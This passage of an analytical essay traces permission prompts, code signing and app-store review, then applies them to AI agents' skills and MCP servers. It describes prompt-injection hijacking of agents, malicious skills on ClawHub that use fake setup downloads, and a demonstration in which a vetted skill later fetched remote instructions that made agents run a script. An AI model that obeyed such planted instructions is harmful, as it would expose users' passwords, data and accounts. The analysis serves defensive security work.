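Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, so this estimate sets *n*, the number of requests per day, at 100. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 percent of dangerous commands. Nobody has published a good figure for *h*, the share of requests that are harmful, so the estimate assumes 1 in 10,000. At these rates, a user would approve the first harmful request after an average of 1 / (100 × 0.0001 × 0.864), or about 116 days. The chance of at least one harmful approval passes 50 percent after about 80 days.

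The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The first row uses the "two prompts a day" that Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, reported in an exchange quoted in Microsoft's *Windows Vista and UAC prompts*. That row assumes that Vista users were as careless as Anthropic's testers.

| Who decides | Requests a day | Harmful requests approved | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista user | 2 | 86.4% | 16 years |
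| Developer early in a session | 100 | 83% | 120 days |
| Developer after 50 prompts | 100 | 95% | 105 days |
| Reviewing model, planted commands | 100 | 11% | 2.5 years |
| Reviewing model, real cases | 100 | 17% | 1.6 years |

If harmful requests were ten times as common, every wait would be a tenth as long, but that guess doesn't affect the comparison between rows. A fresh developer does barely better than a tired one, so asking people to concentrate would lengthen the wait by about two weeks. If Vista's prompts were tolerable as a defense, it was because there were few of them.

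Reducing the number of prompts helps only if some of the removed prompts were for dangerous actions. If a sandbox removes 84 percent of both harmful and harmless requests by making those actions safe, the developer's average wait rises from 116 days to about two years. If it removes only harmless requests, the developer still sees just as many harmful ones, and the wait hardly changes.

At a company with 1,000 developers, even the reviewing model would approve about one harmful action a day, compared with almost nine under manual approval. The formula treats harmful requests as random accidents. But once a web page has hijacked an agent, the next request may well be harmful, and the risk then depends only on the approval rate. Attackers can also practice on the reviewing model, as they can on the agent itself.

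### Windows adopts the phone's prompts

Microsoft decided to add more permission prompts while the makers of coding agents were moving away from them. In February, Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) announced that Windows would ask users for permission, as smartphones do, when a program tries to use files, the camera or the microphone, or to install other software unexpectedly. Users could change their answers later. The plan covers AI agents as well as ordinary programs. An accompanying plan, Windows Baseline Security Mode, is for checking software signatures. Microsoft gave no dates and promised that well-behaved existing programs would keep working.

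The first controls of this kind appeared in August in an experimental version of Windows. Until then, anyone who wanted to use a webcam in Chrome had to let other traditional desktop programs use it too (Windows Central, *Windows 11 is finally fixing a major desktop app privacy flaw*). *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (Huculak, 2026) reports that separate permissions for the camera, microphone and location reached the more stable Beta channel on October 30. Programs that already had access keep it. In mid-November, *I tested Windows 11’s latest features* (Huculak, 2026) still listed stronger privacy options among the features in testing, so most people don't have them yet. The October release did not include the announced prompts for files, which matter most for agents.

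Since an update in December 2025, Windows has required the user's consent for each agent before it can open their personal folders, according to Mills (2026), in *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*. The rule appears to cover only agents that run in Microsoft's separate Agent Workspace, since an agent that the user starts like any other program still has the user's full authority. Consent applies to six folders together, so a user who wants an agent to read one downloaded file has to give it access to all six. Android's old permission list also forced an all-or-nothing choice.

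I expect most people to approve the new Windows prompts out of habit if agents trigger them often. Vendors try prompts first because they are easy to add, break little existing software and leave the decision to the user. Claude Code went from prompts to an optional sandbox and then to having a model review actions by default in eighteen months. The next step should be more limits set in advance, such as which folders an agent can open and where it can send data.

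The evidence for that last step is weaker than the evidence that prompts fail. Windows 7 mostly prompted users less often, and a reviewing model still makes a judgment each time. But auto mode's reviewer is now supposed to refuse certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks for them. Prompts will probably remain for decisions that are rare and easy to understand, such as approving a plan or a large payment.

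## Code signing and what a signature does not prove

When a program requested administrator rights in Vista, the prompt showed the publisher's name if Windows could verify it. The name came from *code signing*, in which a publisher attaches a cryptographic mark to software to show who published it and that nobody has altered it since. A signature doesn't show that the software is safe, and it proves even less about an agent's add-ons, many of which are written in ordinary English.

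### How signing works

ScreenConnect is a program that lets a technician control someone else's PC. Its maker, ConnectWise, has signed it roughly like this:

1. ConnectWise runs the file through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different number.
2. It combines the hash with its *private key*, a secret number that nobody else should have. The result is the signature.
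3. It attaches the signature and a *certificate*, which links the matching public key to ConnectWise, LLC, of Tampa, Florida. DigiCert, a *certificate authority* that checks companies' identities, has signed this certificate. DigiCert's own certificate leads back to one that Windows already trusts, which completes the *certificate chain*.
4. A separate service signs the date, so that the signature stays valid after the certificate expires.
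5. When someone installs or runs the program, Windows computes the hash again, checks it against the signature with the public key, and follows the chain.
6. If a thief gets the private key, DigiCert can *revoke* the certificate by putting it on a public list that Windows can consult.

Small numbers can show how RSA, a common signing method, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the file's hash is 4, ConnectWise raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising 16 to the 3rd power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the remainder no longer matches the hash. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

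### ActiveX and Java applets

In the late 1990s, Sun confined Java applets, which were programs embedded in web pages, to a sandbox. Microsoft's alternative, ActiveX controls, arrived with Internet Explorer 3 in 1996 and ran with the user's full authority. Before installing a control, the browser displayed the publisher's name from the control's signature, made with Microsoft's Authenticode system, and asked the user whether to install it.

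In 1996 Fred McLain showed that a signed control could still do harm. He got a valid certificate and signed a control called Exploder, which shut down the visitor's PC. The certificate authority revoked the certificate, but this could only help later visitors. A shutdown was at least obvious. If a control quietly copied files, the victim might never connect the loss with a web page visited weeks earlier, and a control with full user authority could delete the evidence.

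Code from an honest publisher could also be dangerous. In 1999 the Kak worm spread through email by calling a control that Microsoft had shipped with Internet Explorer. The control could write files to the disk, and Microsoft had mistakenly marked it as safe for web pages to use. Nobody doubted that the control came from Microsoft, but the worm could still use its privileges, which made it a confused deputy.

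Java's sandbox had many holes, and browsers eventually dropped both Java applets and ActiveX. But a hole in a sandbox is a bug that its maker can fix, whereas an ActiveX control that erased the disk was using access it had by design. Chrome's designers later chose confinement for the same reason.

### From optional to required on Windows and the Mac

Windows first made signing compulsory for *drivers*, the software that controls devices such as printers and usually runs inside the kernel. From 2007, the 64-bit edition of Vista would not load unsigned kernel drivers. 64-bit Windows was almost a new platform for drivers. Companies had to rebuild theirs for it anyway, so the rule broke little.

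The rule was weaker than it looked because outside certificate authorities could issue certificates for drivers with no assurance that the drivers were secure (Waxman, 2026, *Advancing Windows driver security*). Developers also kept their own private keys, and thieves stole some of them. Microsoft ended the program in 2021, but Windows kept trusting many of the old drivers until April 2026. New drivers now have to go through Microsoft's own testing and signing, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*.

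Even now, the stricter policy doesn't apply everywhere. On each PC, Windows 11 first records which drivers load over at least 100 hours of use and three restarts. If the PC loads an old driver that the policy would block, the policy stays off and the count starts again. A PC that regularly needs such a driver may never get the protection. Microsoft also keeps a list of reputable old drivers that Windows will still accept.

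Microsoft has been much more cautious with ordinary programs. Smart App Control, added to Windows 11 in 2022, allows only trusted apps or apps with valid certificates. It first monitored how the PC was used and stayed off if it would have caused disruption, according to Pureinfotech's *How to enable Smart App Control protection on Windows 11*. It also required a clean installation of Windows until Microsoft dropped that condition in April 2026, as an employee confirmed on an event page by Poulsen (2025). But most such protections are still off by default or limited to some PCs, and Windows runs a wide range of unsigned software (Windows Latest, *Windows to allow only signed apps and drivers to run by default*, 2026).

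In February 2026, Microsoft announced Windows Baseline Security Mode, under which Windows would run only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. Users and administrators could make exceptions for particular apps.

The first version is much narrower. In November, Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) introduced a preview that checks whether a PC has eight existing protections turned on and gives a single yes or no. Two of the eight concern driver signatures, and none requires apps to be signed. General release should come in 2027, and Microsoft plans to add requirements later. Adobe, 1Password and the game launcher Battle.net are testing the feature, and each app's developer will decide what happens on a PC that fails, according to TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026). Nine months after the announcement,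 Microsoft still planned to require signed apps by default but had given no date.

Apple moved faster with Gatekeeper, a feature introduced in 2012 that by default blocks downloaded Mac programs unless they come from the App Store or a developer with an Apple certificate. Since early 2020 the default settings have also required *notarization*, in which the developer sends each program to Apple for an automated malware scan before release. Apple can then withdraw approval from one program without revoking everything its developer has signed. The scan can miss malware, and in August 2020 researchers found that Apple had notarized versions of Shlayer, a common family of Mac malware. Users can still override Gatekeeper, although Apple added steps to the process in 2024.

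### Android wants a name

Android has required a signature on every app since 2008, but developers could create their own certificates without identifying themselves. A phone could use the signature to confirm that an update came from the same developer as the original app, but not to find out who that developer was.

*A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) announced that Google would require developers to verify their identities and register their apps, even if they distributed them outside Google's store. Frey compared this to an airport ID check, which is separate from screening the bags. Google wants to stop people from returning under a new name after it removes their malware.

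Frey reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from internet sources than on Google Play. Seven months later, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times. Neither figure isolates the effect of identity checks, because Google also reviews the apps on Google Play. Google says that checking developers' identities there since 2023 has helped, but it gave no measurement of this in either announcement.

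Google's Android developer verification rules took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google had planned to cover every app installed in those countries but began with participating app stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will extend the rules worldwide from January 2027, starting with seven distributors and reaching all other sources over several months. By Google's count, registered apps already make up more than 99 percent of installs.

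People can still install unregistered apps, but they have to turn on a developer setting, authenticate, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The wait is meant to disrupt scammers who pressure victims into installing something immediately. Developers can install apps from a computer without waiting.

EFF, the digital-rights group, objects that a driver's license doesn't show whether an app is safe. It also warns that governments will demand access to a database of nearly every Android developer. Someone who writes a privacy tool for dissidents may have good reason to stay out of it. EFF adds that the rule could strengthen Google's hold on app distribution just as a court was ordering the company to loosen it. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that F-Droid,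 a nonprofit store for open-source apps, said the requirement could end its store. heise online's *Android* reports that one of F-Droid's developers criticized Google for promising a bypass without publishing it.

Google has since released the bypass and added free hobbyist accounts that don't require government ID. Hobbyists can share an app with at most 50 devices, which may be enough for a student but not for the developer serving dissidents, so EFF's objection about anonymity still stands. Its point about safety is weaker, because a rule can deter repeat offenders without revealing whether a particular app is safe.

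Android Authority likens the Android rules to Gatekeeper. The table shows when signing or developer verification reached each stage.

| Software | Available | Default | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel drivers | Early 2000s | 2007 (64-bit) | 2007 (64-bit) |
| Windows desktop programs | 1996 | Planned, no date | No |
| Mac programs | 2007 | 2012 | No |
| iPhone apps | 2008 | 2008 | 2008 |
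| Android developers' identities | March 2026 for all developers | September 2026 in four countries | No |

Signing became the default on the Mac eleven years after the release of Mac OS X, and identity checks took eighteen years to become the default on Android. On Windows, signing still isn't the default for desktop programs thirty years after Authenticode. iPhones had signing from the start, as they did isolation.

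### Malware with a valid signature

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, came with drivers signed with a private key apparently stolen from Realtek, a Taiwanese chipmaker. After researchers exposed the worm, the certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16, 2010. Within days, researchers found another driver signed with a key from JMicron, a company in the same business park as Realtek. The signatures were mathematically valid, so Windows accepted them.

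Stuxnet was an unusually expensive attack, but ordinary criminals sign malware too. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 356,000 suspicious Windows files. Of the signed files, 5 to 12 percent were malware and the rest were unwanted programs, such as adware. Certificate authorities had revoked only 17 percent of the certificates used to sign the malware. The paper also found that a file timestamped before the revocation date could still pass the signature check.

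*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş, 2017) examined 325 signed malware files and found that 189 had valid signatures. The other 136 signatures were malformed, in some cases because the attacker had copied them from another program. Windows can detect a copied signature, but more than 30 antivirus products handled such signatures badly. *The Broken Shield* (Kim et al., 2018) found that certificate authorities took more than five months on average to revoke a compromised certificate.

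None of these numbers measures what share of signed software is malicious, because the researchers started from files that someone had already found suspicious. The small amount of signed malware also doesn't prove that signing keeps criminals out. Windows runs unsigned programs, so most criminals had little need for a signature.

Since 2023, publishers have had to keep their private keys in special hardware, which makes the keys harder to steal, but some attackers don't need to steal one. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025), by a former Microsoft manager who was responsible for Authenticode, describes attacks on customers of River Financial. The attackers offered a fake "River desktop app" that was a signed copy of ScreenConnect. ConnectWise, ScreenConnect's maker, had stored the address of the controlling server in a part of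 the signature block that the hash doesn't cover, so the attackers could replace it with their own. Windows still displayed ConnectWise's name as the verified publisher.

Atera, which makes a similar tool, gave each free-trial customer a signed installer with that customer's account details built in. An attacker with an email address could get an installer that carried Atera's genuine signature and reported to the attacker's account.

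Defenders had no good response. Each altered copy had a new hash, so blocking one copy did not stop the next. Blocking the certificate would have disabled the real program for every customer. Microsoft had fixed a related weakness in 2013 but left the fix off by default because it might have broken older software.

### What is signed in the agent world

The maker of an agent's runtime can sign it like any other program. Signing is much patchier for what the agent loads afterward.

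The standard skill format has no field for a signature, but teams that want to detect changes can record a hash themselves. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, advises *pinning* each skill, which means installing it from a fixed version and never from "latest". Pinning shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash, but not who wrote it.

Few teams seem to do even this. In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), a small company reports that none of the 60 skills, plugins and local MCP packages on its main agent computer had been fully pinned. It wrote a script that checks all of them daily in about six seconds. The script caught all ten cases the company planted, including an extra line in a skill's instructions that an existing scanner had missed. Hashes are bound to catch changed files, so the test mostly shows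 how little the company had checked before. The script also enforces a 14-day wait before the company trusts a changed skill again, which gives other people time to discover an attack but can delay a security fix.

The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, checks that a publisher controls the web domain or GitHub account in an MCP server's name. This identifies the publisher but does not show that the code is safe.

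Signatures can also identify agents. In 2025 OpenAI began signing the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, so that a website can distinguish the agent from an impostor. But the agent also signs requests that a prompt injection caused it to make. If a website receives a signed request to transfer money, it can tell that OpenAI's agent sent the request, but not whether the user wanted the transfer.

*GenAI Security — PKI for Zero-Trust AI Agentic Infrastructure* (Alvarez, 2026) proposes certificates for agents and signatures on everything that enters their context. A company could sign its own skills and manuals, but an assistant that could read only signed email would be useless to most people. The signatures could still help systems such as FIDES determine which content to label as trusted.

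### Signed text, unsigned actions

Suppose a respected company signs an agent skill for writing monthly reports. The skill's instructions are to gather the latest figures, run the project's usual conversion script and send the result to the team.

Suppose a signed skill tells an agent to run "the usual script". In one project that script makes a spreadsheet, but in a project downloaded from a stranger it uploads the user's passwords. The signature is valid both times because the skill's text hasn't changed, but it doesn't cover the context or the model, which also affect what the agent does.

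Ordinary programs also depend on things their signatures don't cover, and ScreenConnect shows how an attacker can exploit that. A programmer can avoid ConnectWise's mistake by putting the server address inside the signed part. But a skill's author can't sign everything that determines the skill's actions, because the model has to choose them after reading text that didn't exist when the author signed.

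Pirch and colleagues note that a malicious skill can also replace a trusted tool with a different program, for example by changing the list of folders where the computer looks for commands. The agent then calls the tool by its usual name and runs the attacker's version. They recommend that the runtime keep a fixed list of tools and record where each one came from.

A skill can also keep its real instructions outside its own file. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security firm published a harmless-looking skill that pointed to a web address. After the skill passed every marketplace check, the firm changed the content at that address. The firm sells security products, so it had a reason to make the attack look impressive. But the attack requires no special expertise, and a signature on the file wouldn't have stopped it.

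A user can pin a local MCP server to a hash because the program is on the user's computer. A remote server runs on its operator's computer, so the agent receives only tool descriptions and the results of each call. The usual web certificate confirms that the agent has reached the right domain, but the operator or an intruder can replace the software behind it at any time.

The agent's maker could record a hash of the tool descriptions when the user approves them and ask for approval again if they change. This would catch a weather tool whose description was changed to include a request for the user's address book. It wouldn't catch a tool that started copying every request to a third party without changing its description, or one that returned a hostile instruction along with the forecast.

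### What would move signing on for agents

As of December 2026, signing for skills and MCP servers is optional at best. Careful teams can pin what they install, but nothing comparable to Gatekeeper stops everyone else from using an unsigned skill.

The technology for requiring signed skills already exists. Services such as Sigstore let developers sign software by logging in to an existing account, without buying a certificate or guarding a long-lived key. But a signing rule would block every existing skill whose author hadn't signed it, and as with isolation, the rule becomes more disruptive as more skills appear. A few companies make most of the popular agents, and any of them could begin by warning users about unsigned skills, much as browsers warned about unsigned ActiveX controls.

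Companies that manage their employees' computers could move sooner. In November, Microsoft announced tools that let administrators find 60 types of agents on Windows PCs and restrict the unapproved ones, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). Administrators who decide which agents may run will probably also want to decide which skills those agents may load, and they need a reliable way to recognize approved skills.

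An iPhone app's signature includes a list of special permissions, which the operating system enforces while the app runs. A skill's signature should probably cover permissions too. A report-writing skill, for example, could carry a signed list of the folders, tools and web addresses it needs. The model could still misread the instructions, but the runtime would block the password upload because the stranger's address wasn't on the list. For a remote MCP server, the runtime would have to enforce such limits on the agent's side, by controlling what data each call may send.

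## App stores and marketplaces for agent skills

A signature shows who published a program, but the person installing it must still decide whether to trust the publisher. The company running an app store makes part of that decision for its customers. Suppose a developer submits a flashlight app that secretly copies the phone's contacts. The store's reviewers may refuse it before anyone installs it. If they miss it, the company can later remove it from the one place people get it and close the developer's account.

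In March 2011, after attackers put more than 50 infected copies of popular apps on the Android Market, now Google Play, Google withdrew the apps and then deleted them remotely from people's phones. Certificate authorities, by contrast, often took months to revoke a compromised certificate.

### What review catches

Apple has reviewed every iPhone app since the App Store opened in July 2008. By 2021 it had about 500 reviewers for roughly 100,000 submissions a week, which allows about 12 minutes per submission if each reviewer works 40 hours a week. Apple says it rejected more than 1.9 million of the 7.7 million submissions it reviewed in 2024, though many of the rejected submissions had faults other than malware, such as crashes.

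A twelve-minute review gives a reviewer time to ask why a flashlight app needs access to contacts, but hidden code can easily get through. In 2015 an attacker circulated an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, and developers who used it unknowingly put malicious code in their apps. About 128 million people had downloaded the affected apps, according to internal Apple emails later revealed in court. The sandbox limited what the code could do on each phone, so the iPhone's good security record doesn't come from review alone.

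At first, Google let developers publish Android apps without prior review. In 2012 it announced Bouncer, a system that ran each app on a simulated phone and watched for bad behavior, and in 2015 it added human reviewers. Google now runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app in Google Play and repeats checks after release. In 2025 it blocked 1.75 million apps that broke its rules from the store and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, according to Google (2026).

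### Malware inside and outside Google Play

Google's Android security report for 2018 found a harmful app on 0.08 percent of phones that installed apps only from Google Play and on 0.68 percent of phones that also installed apps from elsewhere, about eight times the rate. These are Google's most useful figures because they compare phones. Its later claims of 50 and then 90 times more malware from internet sources compare sources of malware, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

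These numbers all depend on which apps Google counts as harmful. The share of Google Play downloads that were harmful apps rose from 0.02 percent in 2017 to 0.04 percent in 2018, but only because Google had started to include apps that secretly click on advertisements. Without them, the rate would have fallen by 31 percent.

A bigger problem is that Google uses its own detectors both to clean the store and to measure how clean it is, so malware the detectors miss counts as safe. The security company Zscaler found 239 malicious apps on Google Play, with a total of 42 million downloads in a year, according to *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem*. People who install apps from elsewhere may also take more risks in general, which would widen the gap even if the store did nothing.

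Outside the store, Google's scanner identified 27 million new malicious apps in 2025. Android Authority reports that Google also blocked 266 million attempts to install apps from browsers and messages, but it blocked them partly because the apps requested sensitive permissions, so some were probably legitimate. Google also found that more than 95 percent of installations from the major malware families it linked to financial fraud came from outside stores. Google Play is almost certainly safer than the open internet, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the "90 times" figure implies.

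### Chrome closed its doors and npm mostly didn't

Chrome extensions are small programs that add features to the browser, and many can read every page their user visits. When they appeared in 2010, any website could offer one for installation. Google made this harder in 2012. In May 2014 it limited ordinary Windows users to extensions from its Chrome Web Store, and did the same on Macs in 2015. Google reported that requests for help removing unwanted extensions fell by 75 percent after the Windows change.

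It took about four years because Google controlled the browser and the rule required little work from honest developers. They could upload their existing extensions, whereas Mac developers had to redesign their programs to fit a sandbox.

The store still let through some malware that spread widely. Jagpal and colleagues at Google, in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (2015), reported that nearly 10 percent of submitted extensions were malicious. Google removed half of these within 25 minutes of their creation, but fewer than 100 that escaped early detection infected more than 50 million people. A store that catches nearly all malicious submissions can still expose many users if the few it misses become popular.

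An extension can also become malicious after approval. The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing unused tabs, had about two million users when its developer sold it in 2020. Google disabled it in February 2021 because the new owner's version contained malware.

npm is an open registry of JavaScript packages, which are pieces of code that programmers reuse in their own software. Since 2010, anyone has been able to publish a package without waiting for a reviewer. One program may depend on hundreds of packages by strangers, so a bad one can spread widely. npm's owners tightened the rules in steps, usually after something had gone wrong.

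| Year | New rule | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Limits on withdrawing a package | A developer withdrew an 11-line package and broke thousands of other projects |
| 2017 | Two-factor login available | Packages with names resembling popular ones stole passwords |
| 2022 | Two-factor login required for maintainers of the most popular packages | Attackers took over widely used packages in 2021 |
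| 2025 | Old long-lived publishing keys revoked | A worm spread through stolen keys |

npm took seven years to offer two-factor login and twelve to require it for even its most important publishers. None of these rules required packages to be reviewed before release. In November 2024, Datadog's *MUT-8694* (2024) described one group using both npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, to deliver password-stealing malware to Windows users.

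Package registries were slow to tighten their rules partly out of neglect, but also because programmers want bug fixes within minutes and no group of reviewers could read every update to every package. If npm had required approval, many developers would probably have shared code some other way.

### Who decides what people may install

A company that can remove malware from its app store can also remove software that it or a government dislikes. In 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, which Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. In 2025 it removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the Justice Department asked it to. App stores have also usually charged developers a commission of 15 to 30 percent on digital sales, which gives the stores' owners a financial reason to call every alternative unsafe.

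Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed the game for offering its own payment system. Epic pointed out that Mac users could install programs from anywhere and asked why iPhone users couldn't. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified in May 2021 that Apple found the level of malware on the Mac unacceptable. He said there had been 130 types of Mac malware in the past year, one of which had infected 300,000 machines.

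The judge gave this testimony little weight. Apple collected malware data from Macs but not from iPhones, so Federighi had no measured rates to compare. Apple had also advertised the Mac as safe before the lawsuit. The judge still accepted that Apple's restrictions brought some security benefit, and ruled for Apple on most of the case. The judge also raised the possibility of adding human review to the Mac's notarization scan.

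Apple later did something similar in Europe, where the EU's Digital Markets Act has required it since March 2024 to allow other app stores on iPhones. The law still lets Apple take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the device. Apple uses software and human reviewers to check every iPhone app there for malware and other basic problems, whichever store sells it, but applies its content rules only in its own store. This shows that a company can review software without being its only seller, though the other stores are too small to have really tested Apple's warnings about malware.

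### The attack on ClawHub

ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, began with even fewer controls than npm has now. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher needed only a text file of instructions and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified the publisher's identity.

By February 2, 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had analyzed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found malicious traits in hundreds of them (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). Some were just badly written, but VirusTotal identified all 314 skills from a single account as malicious. One was presented as a way to get data from Yahoo Finance. Its setup instructions required a separate download, which on Windows was a trojan and on a Mac was a program that steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Antivirus programs found nothing wrong with the skill itself because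 it contained almost no code.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them, or 86.3 percent, relied on an old trick, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first. By February 5, researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Banning those accounts removes a lot of malware, but their owners can return under new names for free.

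ClawHub reacted quickly, and in February it began scanning each new skill with VirusTotal, which also uses a language model to summarize what the skill does. OpenClaw approved skills with a clean result, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned everything daily. Android took more than three years to get comparable scanning. OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain English doesn't look like a virus.

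In June ClawHub added a scanner from Nvidia and a check before publication. An AI reviewer now weighs results from three scanners along with the publisher's history, and OpenClaw gives each skill a card that shows its source and what it can do. Later that month ClawHub tightened its naming rules after the security company Manifold found 23 skills falsely using official names. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能* reports that ClawHub removed all of them, though none showed signs of malicious code.

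### How many skills are malicious?

Estimates of how many skills are harmful differ widely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the ClawHub marketplace's own verdicts on 67,453 skills and cites an audit by Koi Security from the start of the February attack. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counts only skills whose harmful behavior its researchers confirmed.

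| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, ClawHub, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ClawHub's own verdicts, end of May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |

Koi counted malicious skills when a few attackers had flooded a small marketplace. ClawHub counted them after removals, when the marketplace had grown more than twentyfold, so the share of malicious skills would have dropped sharply even if the scanning had achieved nothing. ClawHub is also evaluating its own security, as Google does.

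The three scanners rarely agreed. Nvidia's flagged 48.7 percent of all skills and VirusTotal flagged 7.7 percent, but only 468 skills were flagged by all three. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and Nvidia's scanner 14. Koc and colleagues argue that this disagreement is healthy, because VirusTotal looks for known malware and Nvidia's scanner looks for risky instructions. That's a fair point, but ClawHub also rated 25,504 skills "suspicious", more than a third of the total. Android users stopped reading permission warnings that appeared on nearly every app, and people installing skills will probably stop reading a warning this common too.

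Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. Two delivered password stealers through nearly the same fake setup step as in February. Another, called money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers but routed every recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time after installation. An antivirus program has nothing to detect in such a skill, though a person who read the instructions might well have objected. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

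Attackers have continued to publish malicious skills. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count by the security company Acronis. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a family of cloned skills with 1.7 million downloads, to which the publishers later added malicious code. Download counts are a poor measure of victims, however, because the February attackers inflated theirs to climb the rankings.

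### A fake skill and 26,000 agents

The security firm AIR ran the June test of a fake skill that Hoppe describes. AIR presented the skill as a way to build a landing page with a Google design tool, and submitted it to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes. The maintainers accepted it within days, so it appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

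Scanners from Cisco, Nvidia and the skill directory skills.sh all passed the skill, since they examined the files in its package and those were clean. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page it linked to with one that had the agent download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, including some on company accounts.

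Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The weakness is real even if the true figure is much smaller. Three weeks earlier, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) had reported getting malicious skills past ClawHub's scanners, Cisco's, and all three that skills.sh uses. Hoppe found that AIR's file was still in the GitHub collection in September, three months after AIR published its account of the test.

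Amazon's Alexa voice assistant had a similar gap. A study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, cited by Koc and colleagues, found that developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. Phone apps can also fetch new content after review, but Apple restricts downloaded code that changes what an app does, and the sandbox still applies to anything the app downloads. An agent with the user's full authority has no sandbox to limit what a changed skill can do.

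Removing a skill from GitHub is also much harder than removing an app from a store. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July with fake versions of popular coding skills. The original account was gone by late November, but AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the malware, 413 of them copies of other repositories. One of the skills was still on skills.sh and had passed three scans. Yet *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) had flagged none of the 2,512 skills it examined from that directory, so a clean sample is weak evidence that a directory will stay clean.

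### Official directories, with side doors

The largest AI companies run more selective directories. OpenAI began accepting submissions to its ChatGPT app directory in December 2025. It reviews each app before listing it, and developers must resubmit the app if they change a tool's description. They can still change the server behind the app without resubmitting.

Anthropic opened a directory of reviewed MCP servers in July 2025 and added skills from partner companies that December. Microsoft announced a registry of MCP servers for Windows in May 2025, with rules that included signed code, declared permissions and tool definitions that stay fixed while the server runs. As written, Microsoft's rules are the closest of the three to the iPhone's. There are no malware figures comparable to Google's for any of these directories, so we can't say how much safer they are than ClawHub.

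All of them also let users add tools from other sources. Claude Code can install plugins from an ordinary code repository, and developers can connect ChatGPT to MCP servers that OpenAI hasn't reviewed. This resembles Android or the Mac, where the company checks software from the default source but lets determined users install it from elsewhere.

Employers can block those routes on the computers they manage. Trail of Bits advises companies to keep their own collections of approved skills and avoid public marketplaces for sensitive work. AI Engineer describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank reviews skills before its developers receive them. A company needs perhaps a few dozen skills, so people can read them all, which is impossible for a public marketplace with tens of thousands.

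Agents are therefore likely to have both closed stores and open registries. Office workers and people who use agents in the cloud will mostly get add-ons from reviewed directories, because the company that runs the agent controls what it can connect to. Programmers and OpenClaw users will keep using open registries with scanning. Those registries will probably tighten their rules after each attack, as npm did, but faster.

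A fully closed store like the iPhone's would be hard to build for skills. An iPhone can block programs that Apple hasn't approved, but a skill is mostly text, which anyone can paste into a conversation or leave in a file that the agent will read. The runtime can still withhold new permissions from that text. For example, an agent could follow an unlisted skill's advice on formatting a report, while only reviewed skills could install software or connect to a new address.

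## The attacks that forced change, then and now

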